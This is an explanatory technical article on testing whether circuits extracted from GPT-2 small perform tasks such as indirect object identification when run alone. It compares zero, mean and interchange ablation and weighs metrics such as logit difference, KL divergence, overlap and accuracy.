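# Functional faithfulness: testing whether a circuit extracted from a language model performs the task when run alone

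## Circuits in language models and what it means to run one alone

Functional faithfulness is a test for circuits in language models. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers claim performs one particular task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. An experimenter switches off everything outside the circuit, runs the circuit on examples of the task, and counts the correct answers.

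Functional faithfulness tests check whether a circuit performs its task when nothing else in the model is working. For years, this was not the usual check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, mostly kept the rest of the model running on substitute signals and measured how much the output changed. That is a different test because of how the parts of a language model connect.

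### A transformer as a running sum

Most of this research uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by present standards. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It has 12 layers, also called blocks. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the information at each token separately.

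These parts do not hand their results down a line. Each one adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each later part takes the total so far as its input. The total starts out as the embedding, the numbers that stand for the words of the prompt; call it x0. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, illustrate this with a toy transformer of one block, which has two heads, h1 and h2, and an MLP, f1. Both heads work on x0, so after them the total is x0 + h1(x0) + h2(x0). The MLP works on that total and adds its own output to it:

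x1 = x0 + h1(x0) + h2(x0) + f1(x0 + h1(x0) + h2(x0))

(The formula leaves out biases and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as is usual in this literature.)

Note that h2(x0) occurs twice. It stands once on its own, as a direct contribution to the output, and once inside the brackets of f1, as part of what the MLP works on. Those are two separate connections, and an experimenter can cut either one and leave the other. Cutting the connection from h2 to the MLP gives

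x1 = x0 + h1(x0) + h2(x0) + f1(x0 + h1(x0))

The first head is unaffected, and the second head, h2, still computes exactly what it did before and sends its result directly to the output. Only the input of f1 changes, which changes what f1 adds at the end. Removing h2 altogether would be much cruder, because it would delete both of its terms.

### Nodes, edges and masks

The formula can be drawn as a computation graph. Its nodes are the model's components plus an input and an output, and its edges are the signals that pass between them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the rule that a component f that works on a sum a + b gets one edge from a and another from b. The toy model's graph has five nodes and nine edges, with one edge into each head, three into the MLP, and four into the output.

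In GPT-2 small the same rule produces a very dense graph. Since the residual stream is a sum, each component connects to every component in all earlier layers. A head in the last layer receives 144 separate signals, one from the input and 13 from each of the 11 earlier layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) helped establish the practice of giving separate incoming edges to each of a head's three inputs, called query, key and value. The query and key determine which earlier words the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. With this split, GPT-2 small has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output) and 32,491 edges, which Conmy and colleagues give as 32,000. Without it, the same model has 11,611 edges. Two papers' edge counts are therefore comparable only if both drew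 the graph the same way.

A mask defines a circuit by listing a one for each edge it keeps and a zero for each edge it removes. Edge density is the percentage of edges kept. One circuit that Chen and colleagues found keeps 1,158 edges, a density of 3.56%. Masks can also apply to weights, the individual numbers that training sets inside the heads and MLPs. A zero in the mask sets the corresponding weight to zero, and weight density is the percentage of weights kept.

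The toy model makes it easy to see what running a circuit alone amounts to. Take the circuit that consists of just two edges, from the input to h1 and from h1 to the output. Its density is two in nine, or 22%, and with everything else switched off the whole model shrinks to

x1 = h1(x0)

The circuit leaves out the second head and the MLP. The direct route from input to output also counts as an edge, and this circuit does not include it, so the bare x0 at the front of the formula is gone too. The remaining weights keep the values they had in the full model, with no retraining at this point.

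In an ordinary transformer, all components read from the same running total. Once some edges are removed, each component needs a different sum. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) therefore store the output of every earlier component in a list and build each component's input from that list, which takes more memory than keeping a single total.

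### What goes in place of a missing signal

So far, cutting an edge has meant deleting a term from a sum, but there are other ways to do it. Switching a part off is called ablation, and three kinds matter here.

- Zero ablation replaces the part's signal with zeros, so that the term drops out.
- Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a set of prompts.
- Interchange ablation, also called resampling or patching, replaces the signal with the one the same part has on a different prompt.

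For the edge from h2 to the MLP, the three differ only in what f1 gets besides x0 + h1(x0). It gets nothing, or the average output of h2, or the output of h2 on some other sentence. Bhaskar and colleagues put the interchange version into a formula that covers the other two if one changes the substitute. For every incoming edge, a component receives

z × (real signal) + (1 − z) × (substitute signal)

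where z is the edge's entry in the mask.

The other sentence in an interchange ablation is usually a near copy of the first with the clue removed. For example, changing the second "John" to "Katie" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" makes either Mary or John a sensible ending. Under mean and interchange ablation, the network stays at full size and the parts outside the circuit still contribute activations. Only zero ablation leaves the circuit by itself. Researchers disagree about which kind of ablation gives the fairest test, but the original definition of functional faithfulness uses zero ablation.

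### The tasks

Three tasks recur in the experiments. Each consists of short prompts that the model has to continue with the right word.

| Task | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | After John and Mary went to the office, John gave a ring to | Mary | John | 50% |
| BLiMP agreement | Raymond is selling this | sketch | sketches | 50% |
| PARAREL facts | The capital city of Canada is | Ottawa | any other word | near 0% |

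The last column matters as much as the accuracy figures, because a score of 52% is about chance on IOI but on PARAREL means the circuit has kept much of the model's ability to do the task.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built the indirect object identification (IOI) dataset from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The full GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49% because other words also receive some probability. Accuracy on IOI ignores those other words, so if a circuit gives the right name, "Mary", a probability of 2% and the wrong name, "John", 1%, the example counts as correct.

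BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, contains 67 sets of paired sentences that are almost identical, except that only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. Yu and colleagues use the six sets in which the word that makes the sentence grammatical or ungrammatical comes last, because GPT-2 predicts from left to right. Two of these sets concern reflexive pronouns ("Katherine can't help herself" or "himself"), and the other four concern nouns that must agree with a word such as "this" or "those".

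PARAREL is a collection of 27,738 facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Yu and colleagues use the 12 of its 38 relations that have a single right answer which can come at the end of the prompt. GPT-2 small gets many of these facts wrong, so they also discard every prompt that the full model answers incorrectly. A PARAREL score of 90% therefore means that the circuit reproduces 90% of the full model's correct answers, not that it gets 90% of all the facts right.

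### Faithful, complete, minimal

The idea that a circuit should be able to perform its task dates back to the IOI task. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and most later work starts from them. In their notation, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one.

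The first criterion, faithfulness, is that the circuit C should perform the task as well as the model M does, so the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, should be small. The IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads, scores 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's score.

Faithfulness is not enough by itself, as Wang and colleagues show with a hypothetical model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can supply the answer. One of these circuits is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of how the model works. They therefore add a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit C and the model M to score alike after any set K of the circuit's parts is removed from both. That is, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K, where F is the score and ∖ means "without". If K is the whole of the first circuit, nothing is left of C, but the model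 can still answer using the second circuit, so the difference in scores exposes the omission.

The third criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit have no surplus parts. For every part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts such that, once K is removed, also removing v changes the score substantially. K has to be removed first because parts can be redundant. In the made-up model, removing one part of the first circuit does no harm while the second circuit can still do the task.

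Redundancy also occurs in real language models. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Their circuit includes those backup heads, but it still did badly on the hardest check of completeness. There are too many sets K to test them all. Random choices of K revealed no serious problem, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. Closeness to the model's score is also a poor guide to which circuit is the better explanation. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full 26-head circuit, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

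The 26 heads never ran alone in the sense of the toy example. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, after finding that zeros gave noisy results. They ablated only attention heads, so all 12 MLPs kept running. This matters because the model can't do the task when every MLP after the first is turned off.

### How the test got its name

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (first version, July 2024), Lei Yu, Jingcheng Niu, Zining Zhu and Gerald Penn argue that if the first criterion, faithfulness, means that the circuit can perform the task, then one should measure its performance on the task with the rest of the model set to zero. They call this measure "functional faithfulness" to distinguish it from the older ones. To check completeness, they remove the circuit instead of sampling sets K, and measure the accuracy of its complement (everything else in the model), which should drop to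 the level of guessing. The well-known IOI circuit did hardly better than chance by these standards.

The version published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, adds a fifth author, Xi Chen. In it, Yu and colleagues rename the measure "functional fidelity" and describe the earlier name as quaint. The 2024 name referred only to accuracy, but the new one also covers KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the model's. They still measure accuracy with everything outside the circuit set to zero.

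The 2025 version also introduces the word "sheaf", in the agricultural sense. Yu and colleagues reasonably objected that "circuit" meant different things in different papers: a set of features and the connections between them, one half of the computation inside a single head, a collection of heads, or a collection of edges. They define a sheaf as a set of edges and weights that preserves the model's performance on a task when run in isolation. A sheaf therefore works alone by definition, whereas a circuit has to be tested. Chen and colleagues keep that distinction in 2026 but use "sheaf" only for sets of edges.

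### Why insist on working alone?

Yu and colleagues write that, except for rather esoteric purposes, "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves."

Their main reason is that parts of a model can be important to a task without being sufficient for it. The usual search for an IOI circuit looks for the edges that, when disturbed, do most to push the model from "Mary" towards "John". The parts it finds may not perform the task on their own, just as a radio needs its fuse but a fuse alone can't play anything. Substitute signals make this easy to miss, because an average, or a signal from a near-identical sentence, may still carry much of the information the task requires, in which case the supposedly absent parts help to produce the answer.

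They also have a practical reason, since a part that works alone can be put to use, for example by combining it with another. Yu and colleagues merged pairs of sheaves for different BLiMP tasks, keeping every edge and weight that was in either, and tested the result on both tasks. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 100%, which is encouraging, but on one of the pronoun tasks it fell from 100% to 80.3% after a merger with a sheaf for irregular nouns.

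Even so, "esoteric" seems too strong. Someone who wants to know which head to alter to change an answer needs a list of the important parts and may not care whether those parts work alone. A circuit can also fail alone because of how the other components were removed. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant offset, which zero ablation removes. So a failure does not prove that the circuit contains the wrong parts, but it is evidence against the claim that those parts perform the task without the others. A paper that describes its circuit as one that "implements" or "performs" a task invites readers to believe that claim.

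## Scoring the circuit: task accuracy, logit difference, KL divergence and overlap

A circuit run alone still assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary on every prompt. To judge the circuit, an experimenter has to reduce these probabilities to one number, and depending on the measure chosen, a circuit that fails can get a perfect score. Logit difference, KL divergence and overlap with a known circuit were all in use before Yu and colleagues proposed task accuracy, and all four can be misleading.

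### Logit difference

Wang and colleagues score their IOI circuit by |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) and F(C) are the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and logits are the raw scores the model computes for each word before softmax turns them into probabilities. Yu and colleagues object that people use language models through their probabilities, not their logits, and that a few extreme prompts can distort an average of unnormalised numbers.

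The complaint about raw logits is weak when only two words are compared. Softmax exponentiates both logits and divides by the same total, so the difference between the logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John". Outliers are a problem, though, as an invented example with four prompts shows.

| | Logit differences | Mean | Share of the model's mean | Accuracy |
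|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit A | 12.6, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 3 | 100% | 25% |
| Circuit B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 100% |

Circuit A's mean score equals the model's, so the gap between them is zero and the circuit counts as perfectly faithful, even though it picks the wrong name on three out of four prompts. Circuit B picks the right name every time, but its margin is so small that it recovers only a tenth of the model's score. Averaging the absolute gap on each prompt would reveal circuit A's mismatch with the model (its average gap is 4.8, against 2.7 for B). B would still do poorly on any score that measures the margin in favor of the right name.

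### Putting the score on a common scale

A gap of 0.2 means nothing until one knows how far the score can move. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore normalise it:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is whatever measure suits the task, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every edge switched off. Because they use interchange ablation, their empty circuit is the full model running on the corrupted prompts, which are near copies of the originals with the clue changed. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model. They look for circuits that reach 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

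For tasks with one right answer, m is usually the logit difference. That works badly when there are several right answers, as in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which any number above 41 completes sensibly. Adding up logits makes no sense because they are not on a fixed scale. Hanna and colleagues therefore use the probability difference here, which is the total probability of the right endings minus the total probability of the wrong ones.

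The resulting ranges differ greatly between tasks. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" followed by "are" or "is"), GPT-2 small scores −0.16 on corrupted prompts and 0.16 on normal ones. On naming the country that a capital belongs to, it scores −6.72 and 6.12. A shortfall of 0.2 is more than 60% of the first range but less than 2% of the second, so Hanna and colleagues normalise the scores before comparing tasks.

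However, equal normalised scores don't imply equal ability. One can calculate from the baselines how much of the range a circuit must recover before it favours the correct answer on average.

| Task | Measure | Corrupted prompts | Normal prompts | Faithfulness at which the average turns positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | logit difference | 0.03 | 3.80 | already positive at 0 |
| Later year | probability difference | −0.46 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
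| Subject–verb agreement | probability difference | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Country of a capital | logit difference | −6.72 | 6.12 | 0.52 |
| Gender bias | logit difference | −3.22 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The gender-bias task uses prompts such as "The nurse said that", which GPT-2 tends to continue with "she". The corrupted version replaces the nurse with a man. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.5 on this task has an average logit difference of −1.17, so it still favours the opposite pronoun to the one the full model favours. On IOI, a circuit with the same faithfulness has a logit difference of 1.9 and clearly favours the right name.

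The scale also depends on the ablation. Under zero ablation, the empty circuit sends nothing to the output and gives the same answer to every prompt, so the experimenter has to measure m(∅) again. A score of 0.85 on the new scale is therefore not equivalent to Hanna and colleagues' 0.85.

Hanna and colleagues prefer faithfulness mainly because a circuit is supposed to stand in for the model, and studying a circuit that behaves differently can lead to false conclusions about the model. Several heads in GPT-2 small work against the IOI task by lowering the score of the right name, so a circuit without them may do better than the model does. Hanna and colleagues want such heads in the circuit, so they select edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts. They suspect that one of their own circuits, which reached full faithfulness on naming a category ("diamonds, and other" followed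 by "gems"), did so by leaving out important parts that hurt performance.

The target is therefore 1, not the highest possible score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, which penalizes a circuit for overshooting 1 just as it does for falling short.

They also found that the ratio is unreliable on single prompts. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges but about 80 for a larger circuit, even though the larger circuit was not behaving erratically. Extreme values tended to occur on prompts where the full model's score barely differed between the normal and corrupted versions, which makes the denominator close to zero. It is safer to average m over all prompts before dividing. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, average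 the ratios of single prompt pairs, but only after discarding every pair for which the denominator is 0.5 or less.

### KL divergence over the whole vocabulary

Conmy and colleagues compare the circuit's entire output distribution with the model's:

KL(M ‖ C) = Σ p_M(w) × ln( p_M(w) / p_C(w) )

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, and p_M and p_C are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to that word. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. The formula works for any task, since nobody has to specify a wrong answer.

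Suppose that the next word has these probabilities:

| | Mary | John | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Circuit | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

If all the other words are grouped as a single outcome, the three terms are 0.593, 0.046 and −0.250, which add up to a divergence of about 0.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Counting those words separately could raise this total but not lower it. If we keep only the two names and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, the model gives "Mary" 93.3%, the circuit gives her 93.8%, and the divergence falls to about 0.0001 nats. The circuit therefore matches the model almost exactly on the choice between Mary and John, and nearly all of the 0.39 comes from how much probability goes to the other words.

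Yu and colleagues think this makes KL divergence unfit for judging circuits. They accept it as standard for model compression, where the small model is meant to do everything the large one does. In their view, a circuit only has to keep its performance on one task and should not be penalised for handling other words differently. They compute their own 2024 KL figures over the possible answers only, so these are not comparable with whole-vocabulary figures from other papers.

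Yu and colleagues' argument is strong if IOI means choosing between two names, because the other words are then irrelevant. It is much weaker if IOI means continuing the sentence with "Mary". In that case, a circuit that gives "Mary" a probability of 30% where the model gives 70% has lost much of the ability, and the full divergence reflects the loss. A low divergence doesn't guarantee good answers in either case, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) counts how often the worse of two circuits has the lower KL divergence.

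KL also has numerical problems unrelated to circuits. Softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, but a computer may round a very small probability down to zero, and if p_C(w) is zero, the divergence becomes infinite. Wu and colleagues had this problem with Pythia-160M, another small language model, so they left KL out of their main results.

Rounding errors matter more when researchers use KL to rank single edges during the search for a circuit, because most edges have little effect and their true scores are tiny. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that, at the default 32-bit precision, a widely used library miscalculates the score for 19%, 46% and 59% of the edges in three GPT-2 settings, counting a score as wrong if it is negative or more than 10% off. Thousands of the scores are negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Computing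 the divergence from the logits produced no wrong scores at this precision. Such errors matter much less for a finished circuit with a divergence of 0.39, but they may already have affected which edges were included in it.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers can also score a circuit without running it, by comparing its parts with those of a circuit worked out by hand. A common measure is intersection over union, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of parts that circuits A and B share divided by the number in at least one of them. Precision is the share of the new circuit's parts that are also in the known one, and recall is the share of the known circuit's parts that are also in the new one.

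In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a variant called ROC AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random part of the hand-made circuit above a random part outside it. Their method averages 97% on three tasks. They also report faithfulness, which is wise given what Hanna and colleagues found.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On the later-year task, the corresponding circuit reached 51%. A circuit can therefore contain nearly all the right components and still fail to perform the task.

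Two circuits can overlap heavily and still differ in faithfulness, because some edges matter more than others. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input to the first MLP is essential for several tasks, but a count of shared edges gives it the same weight as any other. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges overlapped heavily with circuits that worked but were completely unfaithful, probably in large part because they lacked this edge.

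Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on each other's tasks to test whether overlap at least shows that two tasks use the same mechanism. Node overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness on the other task, but it predicted little between the obvious extremes, where circuits with nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and identical circuits succeed. For example, the circuits for naming categories and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

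The hand-made IOI circuit used as the reference performs at about chance when run alone, so a method that reproduced it exactly would get a perfect overlap score for a circuit that can't do the task. Yu and colleagues agree with Hanna and colleagues on this point, but the two groups disagree about what to measure instead. Hanna and colleagues think overlap could be a rough check on completeness, though this only helps if the manual analysis is right.

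### Accuracy and agreement

Task accuracy is the simplest of the scores:

accuracy = (number of prompts on which C gives the right answer) / (number of prompts)

Task accuracy is the natural metric for the claim that a circuit can perform the task. In the example with four prompts, it correctly separates circuit A, which fails, from circuit B, which succeeds. But it records only whether the circuit prefers the correct answer, not by how much. Circuit B would still score 100% if its margin shrank from 0.3 to 0.003, at which point a tiny disturbance could flip every answer. Punzo and colleagues report both accuracy and faithfulness for circuits that predict whether a sentence such as "The victim was examined by the" continues with an animate noun. Their circuit for Qwen 3 4B, which keeps 1.74% of the edges, has an accuracy of 97% and a faithfulness of 85%. It nearly always favors the correct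 kind of noun, but on average less strongly than the full model does.

A circuit's task accuracy depends on which words the right word is compared with. On IOI and BLiMP, the right word only needs a higher probability than one wrong word. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a longer list of alternatives for each task, and the strictest version requires the right word to be the most probable in the whole vocabulary. A circuit that gives "Mary" 2%, "John" 1% and "the" 30% passes the two-way comparison but fails the strictest version, and it would usually not produce a name if it were used to generate the next word.

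Accuracy also rewards a circuit for being right where the model is wrong. That may be welcome in a tool, but it is a fault in an explanation of the model. The remedy is to compare the answers directly:

agreement = (number of prompts on which C and M give the same answer) / (number of prompts)

If the model and the circuit each get 90% of a set of two-way choices right, their accuracy is the same whether they agree on every prompt or, because they make different mistakes, on as few as 80% of them. On IOI, the circuit's accuracy and its agreement with the model can differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, because the full GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes. On Yu and colleagues' filtered PARAREL prompts, the two scores are identical. For the gender-bias task, only agreement makes sense, because there is no correct pronoun after "The nurse said that" and a faithful circuit has to reproduce the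 model's prejudice.

*Circuit Condensation* reports KL divergence and agreement alongside accuracy because accuracy alone does not show whether a circuit reproduces the model's output. Punzo and colleagues go further and make faithfulness their main score, citing Hanna and colleagues as having shown that accuracy is not enough. That overstates the earlier finding, since Hanna and colleagues compared faithfulness with overlap, not accuracy. Their remarks about heads that hurt performance do support the conclusion, however, because a circuit can omit all of those heads and still have perfect accuracy.

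Accuracy seems the right score to put first when testing whether a circuit works alone. The same run also provides agreement and the average margin with almost no extra computation, and a paper that claims to explain the model needs to report both.

### Correcting for chance and sampling error

An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. The correction has the same shape as normalised faithfulness, with guessing in place of the empty circuit:

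corrected accuracy = (accuracy of C − chance) / (accuracy of M − chance)

In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that the circuit from Conmy and colleagues' automated search was 51.6% accurate on IOI. Chance is 50% and the full model scores 99.3%, so the circuit recovers about 3% of the model's above-chance accuracy.

Even the 3% may be luck. If a circuit guesses on N two-way prompts, the standard error of its accuracy (the typical distance between its score and 50%) is

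√(0.5 × 0.5 / N)

Yu and colleagues used 1,280 prompts, which gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The circuit got about 660 right, where guessing would get 640 on average. This is 1.6 points above chance, or just over one standard error, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight. The circuit would have needed 52.8% accuracy to be two standard errors above chance.

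This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but IOI prompts share a few sentence templates. A circuit that happens to favor the correct answer on one template may do so for hundreds of prompts at once. If so, the uncertainty is larger than 1.4 points, and reporting the accuracy for each template separately would show how much larger.

Chance accuracy also depends on how a task is scored. Punzo and colleagues test the full models on pairs of prompts and count a pair as correct only if the model prefers an animate noun after one prompt and an inanimate noun after the other. Random guessing would pass 25% of the pairs, so GPT-2 small's 49.5% is about twice the chance level, whereas the same score on IOI would be no better than guessing. A model that always preferred animate nouns would score zero, so paired prompts are useful for detecting circuits that have kept only a fixed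 preference for one kind of answer.

The same worry applies to the PARAREL facts. Guessing random words would score close to 0%, but if one answer were correct for a fifth of the prompts in some relation, a circuit that always produced that word would score 20% without retrieving any fact. The score of the best constant answer is therefore the fairer baseline.

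## Switching off the rest of the model: zeros, averages or borrowed activations

A circuit's accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter substituted for the activations of the rest of the model. The same circuit can get every answer right when those activations are replaced with their averages, yet do no better than guessing when they are replaced with zeros.

Suppose the neuron computes

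ReLU(s + c − 3)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The signal s depends on the prompt and is either 0 or 2. The signal c comes from another component, which supplies 2 on every prompt. In the full model, the neuron therefore outputs 1 when s is 2 and 0 when s is 0. Now take a circuit that keeps the neuron and the source of s but leaves out the component that supplies c.

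| Value used for c | Sum when s = 0 | Sum when s = 2 | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model: 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Mean ablation: 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Interchange ablation: 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Zero ablation: 0 | −3 | −1 | 0 and 0 |

The circuit works perfectly with an average or a borrowed signal, but with zeros the neuron never fires. Both results are valid. Nobody could work out s from c, but the neuron can't function without c, so whether the source of c belongs in the circuit depends on what one wants a circuit to contain.

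### Do substitute signals leak the answer?

Yu and colleagues favour zeros because they think the other substitutes let the removed parts keep contributing to the task. To support this, they compared the replacement signals with the originals. They ran GPT-2 small on normal and corrupted prompts and calculated the cosine similarity between the two signals on every edge (1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles). The corrupted prompts change the word that determines the answer, so "Katherine can't help" becomes "He can't help", and a question about the capital of Canada becomes one about China. For comparison, they also replaced the whole prompt with an unrelated sentence.

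| Task | Mean | Interchange | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP agreement | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| PARAREL facts | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that an edge may still pass a lot of task-related information to the output when its signal is replaced with an average or a borrowed one, which would make tests that use these replacements too lenient.

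The figures don't establish that, because two signals can be nearly identical just by sharing a large constant part, which need not have anything to do with the answer. In the ReLU example, the average of c equals c exactly but contains no information about s. Similarly, if an edge carries (22, 1) when the answer is Mary and (22, −1) when it is John, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 483/485, or 0.996. This matches the interchange figure for IOI, even though the part that determines the answer has the opposite sign. GPT-2's signals do seem to have a large shared part, since even unrelated sentences give similarities of nearly 0.6.

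Most edges have little to do with any one task, so averaging over all of them also hides big changes on the few that matter. In GPT-2, the signals at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it, so every signal before the changed word is the same in both runs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", eight of the 13 words come before the second "John". Yu and colleagues do not state which word positions they averaged over, but if they used all of them, more than half of the comparisons on such a prompt would be between identical signals.

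A more direct check is to replace activations throughout the model and see whether it can still answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, did this on a task where Pythia 2.8B has to say which of three sports a famous player plays. Accuracy was roughly 33% with averages, the same as guessing. It was 0% with activations borrowed from a player of a different sport, because these carried a wrong answer. Neither substitute gave the model the right answer on this task.

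Even this check could miss something, because signals that are useless alone may still help a circuit. An IOI prompt and its near copy both mention Mary and John, so signals borrowed from the copy can narrow the choice to those two names and leave the circuit only to pick between them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the substitute is statistically independent of the prompt, and partial if it depends on the prompt. Borrowing signals from a near copy is partial ablation, while substituting zeros, averages or signals from a randomly drawn prompt is total ablation.

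Yu and colleagues' worry about leaks is therefore reasonable for near copies but weak for averages. An average over a fixed set of prompts is the same whichever name is right, so it contains no more information about the current prompt than a zero does. It does preserve everything the prompts have in common, which can help the circuit a great deal.

### What zeros do to the parts that remain

Yu and colleagues name three groups of critics of zero ablation: Wang and colleagues, Conmy and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, a test that swaps in activations that should make no difference if one's explanation of the circuit is right. All three groups object that zeros take the network too far from any state it could actually enter. Wang and colleagues also consider zero an arbitrary value. For example, if a component normally outputs about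 2, setting it to 0 doesn't switch it off any more than setting it to 5 would.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage a substitute can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the replaced part carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Both forms of spoofing occur in the ReLU example. With c set to zero, a prompt with s = 2 gives a sum of −1, which the intact neuron receives when s = 0. A prompt with s = 0 gives −3, which the intact neuron never receives. There is no deletion, because c carried no information about the prompt.

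Zeros also interfere with layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the formula for the toy transformer left out. Before every head and MLP, and again before the output, GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the numbers in its running total and divides them by their standard deviation. Suppose the circuit contributes (1, −1, 0, 0) to the total and the rest of the model always contributes (0, 0, 7, −7). The sum has a standard deviation of 5, so the next component receives the circuit's part as 0.2 and −0.2. If zeros replace the rest of the model, the standard deviation drops to 0.71 and the same part arrives as 1.4 and −1.4. It is now about seven times as strong, so the components that receive it may respond very differently.

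Averages don't disturb the normalisation here because the signals from the rest of the model are constant. When those signals vary, they partly cancel, so their average is shorter than a typical signal and mean ablation can disturb the normalisation too. Borrowed signals have realistic lengths, but they come from a different prompt than the circuit's own signals, and the combination may never occur in a normal run of the model.

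Yu and colleagues reject the critics' objection to zero ablation. Wang and colleagues had written that zeros gave noisy results, without publishing precise figures. Yu and colleagues attribute the noise to the way Wang and colleagues found their circuit. They can also point to the circuits from their own search method, which perform IOI almost perfectly under zero ablation.

That is good evidence that a circuit can survive zeros, but it is a less convincing reason to judge other people's circuits with them. Yu and colleagues searched with the zeros already in place, so their method could include parts that supplied the missing constants and choose edges that still worked after the change in normalisation. Wang and colleagues found their circuit with borrowed activations and tested it with averages. Both substitutes preserve constants, so nothing in their method would have led them to include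 such parts. Their circuit's failure under zeros could come from a missing constant just as well as from a missing step in choosing between the names.

### The same circuit under different tests

Choosing between zeros and averages is one of the decisions in testing a circuit. Miller and colleagues list six such decisions and found that seven well-known circuit papers each used a different combination.

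| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, learned features |
| Kind of part | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Substitute | Zeros, averages, signals from another prompt, random noise |
| Word positions | All of them, or only those that the circuit does not use |
| Direction | Damage a run on a normal prompt, or repair a run on a corrupted one |
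| What to replace | The circuit, or everything outside it |

The last two decisions determine whether the experimenter isolates the circuit. One common test runs the model on a corrupted prompt, pastes in the circuit's activations from the normal prompt, and checks whether this restores the right answer. The pasted activations can then travel through edges outside the circuit. Tests of functional faithfulness prevent this by running the model on the normal prompt and replacing everything outside the circuit.

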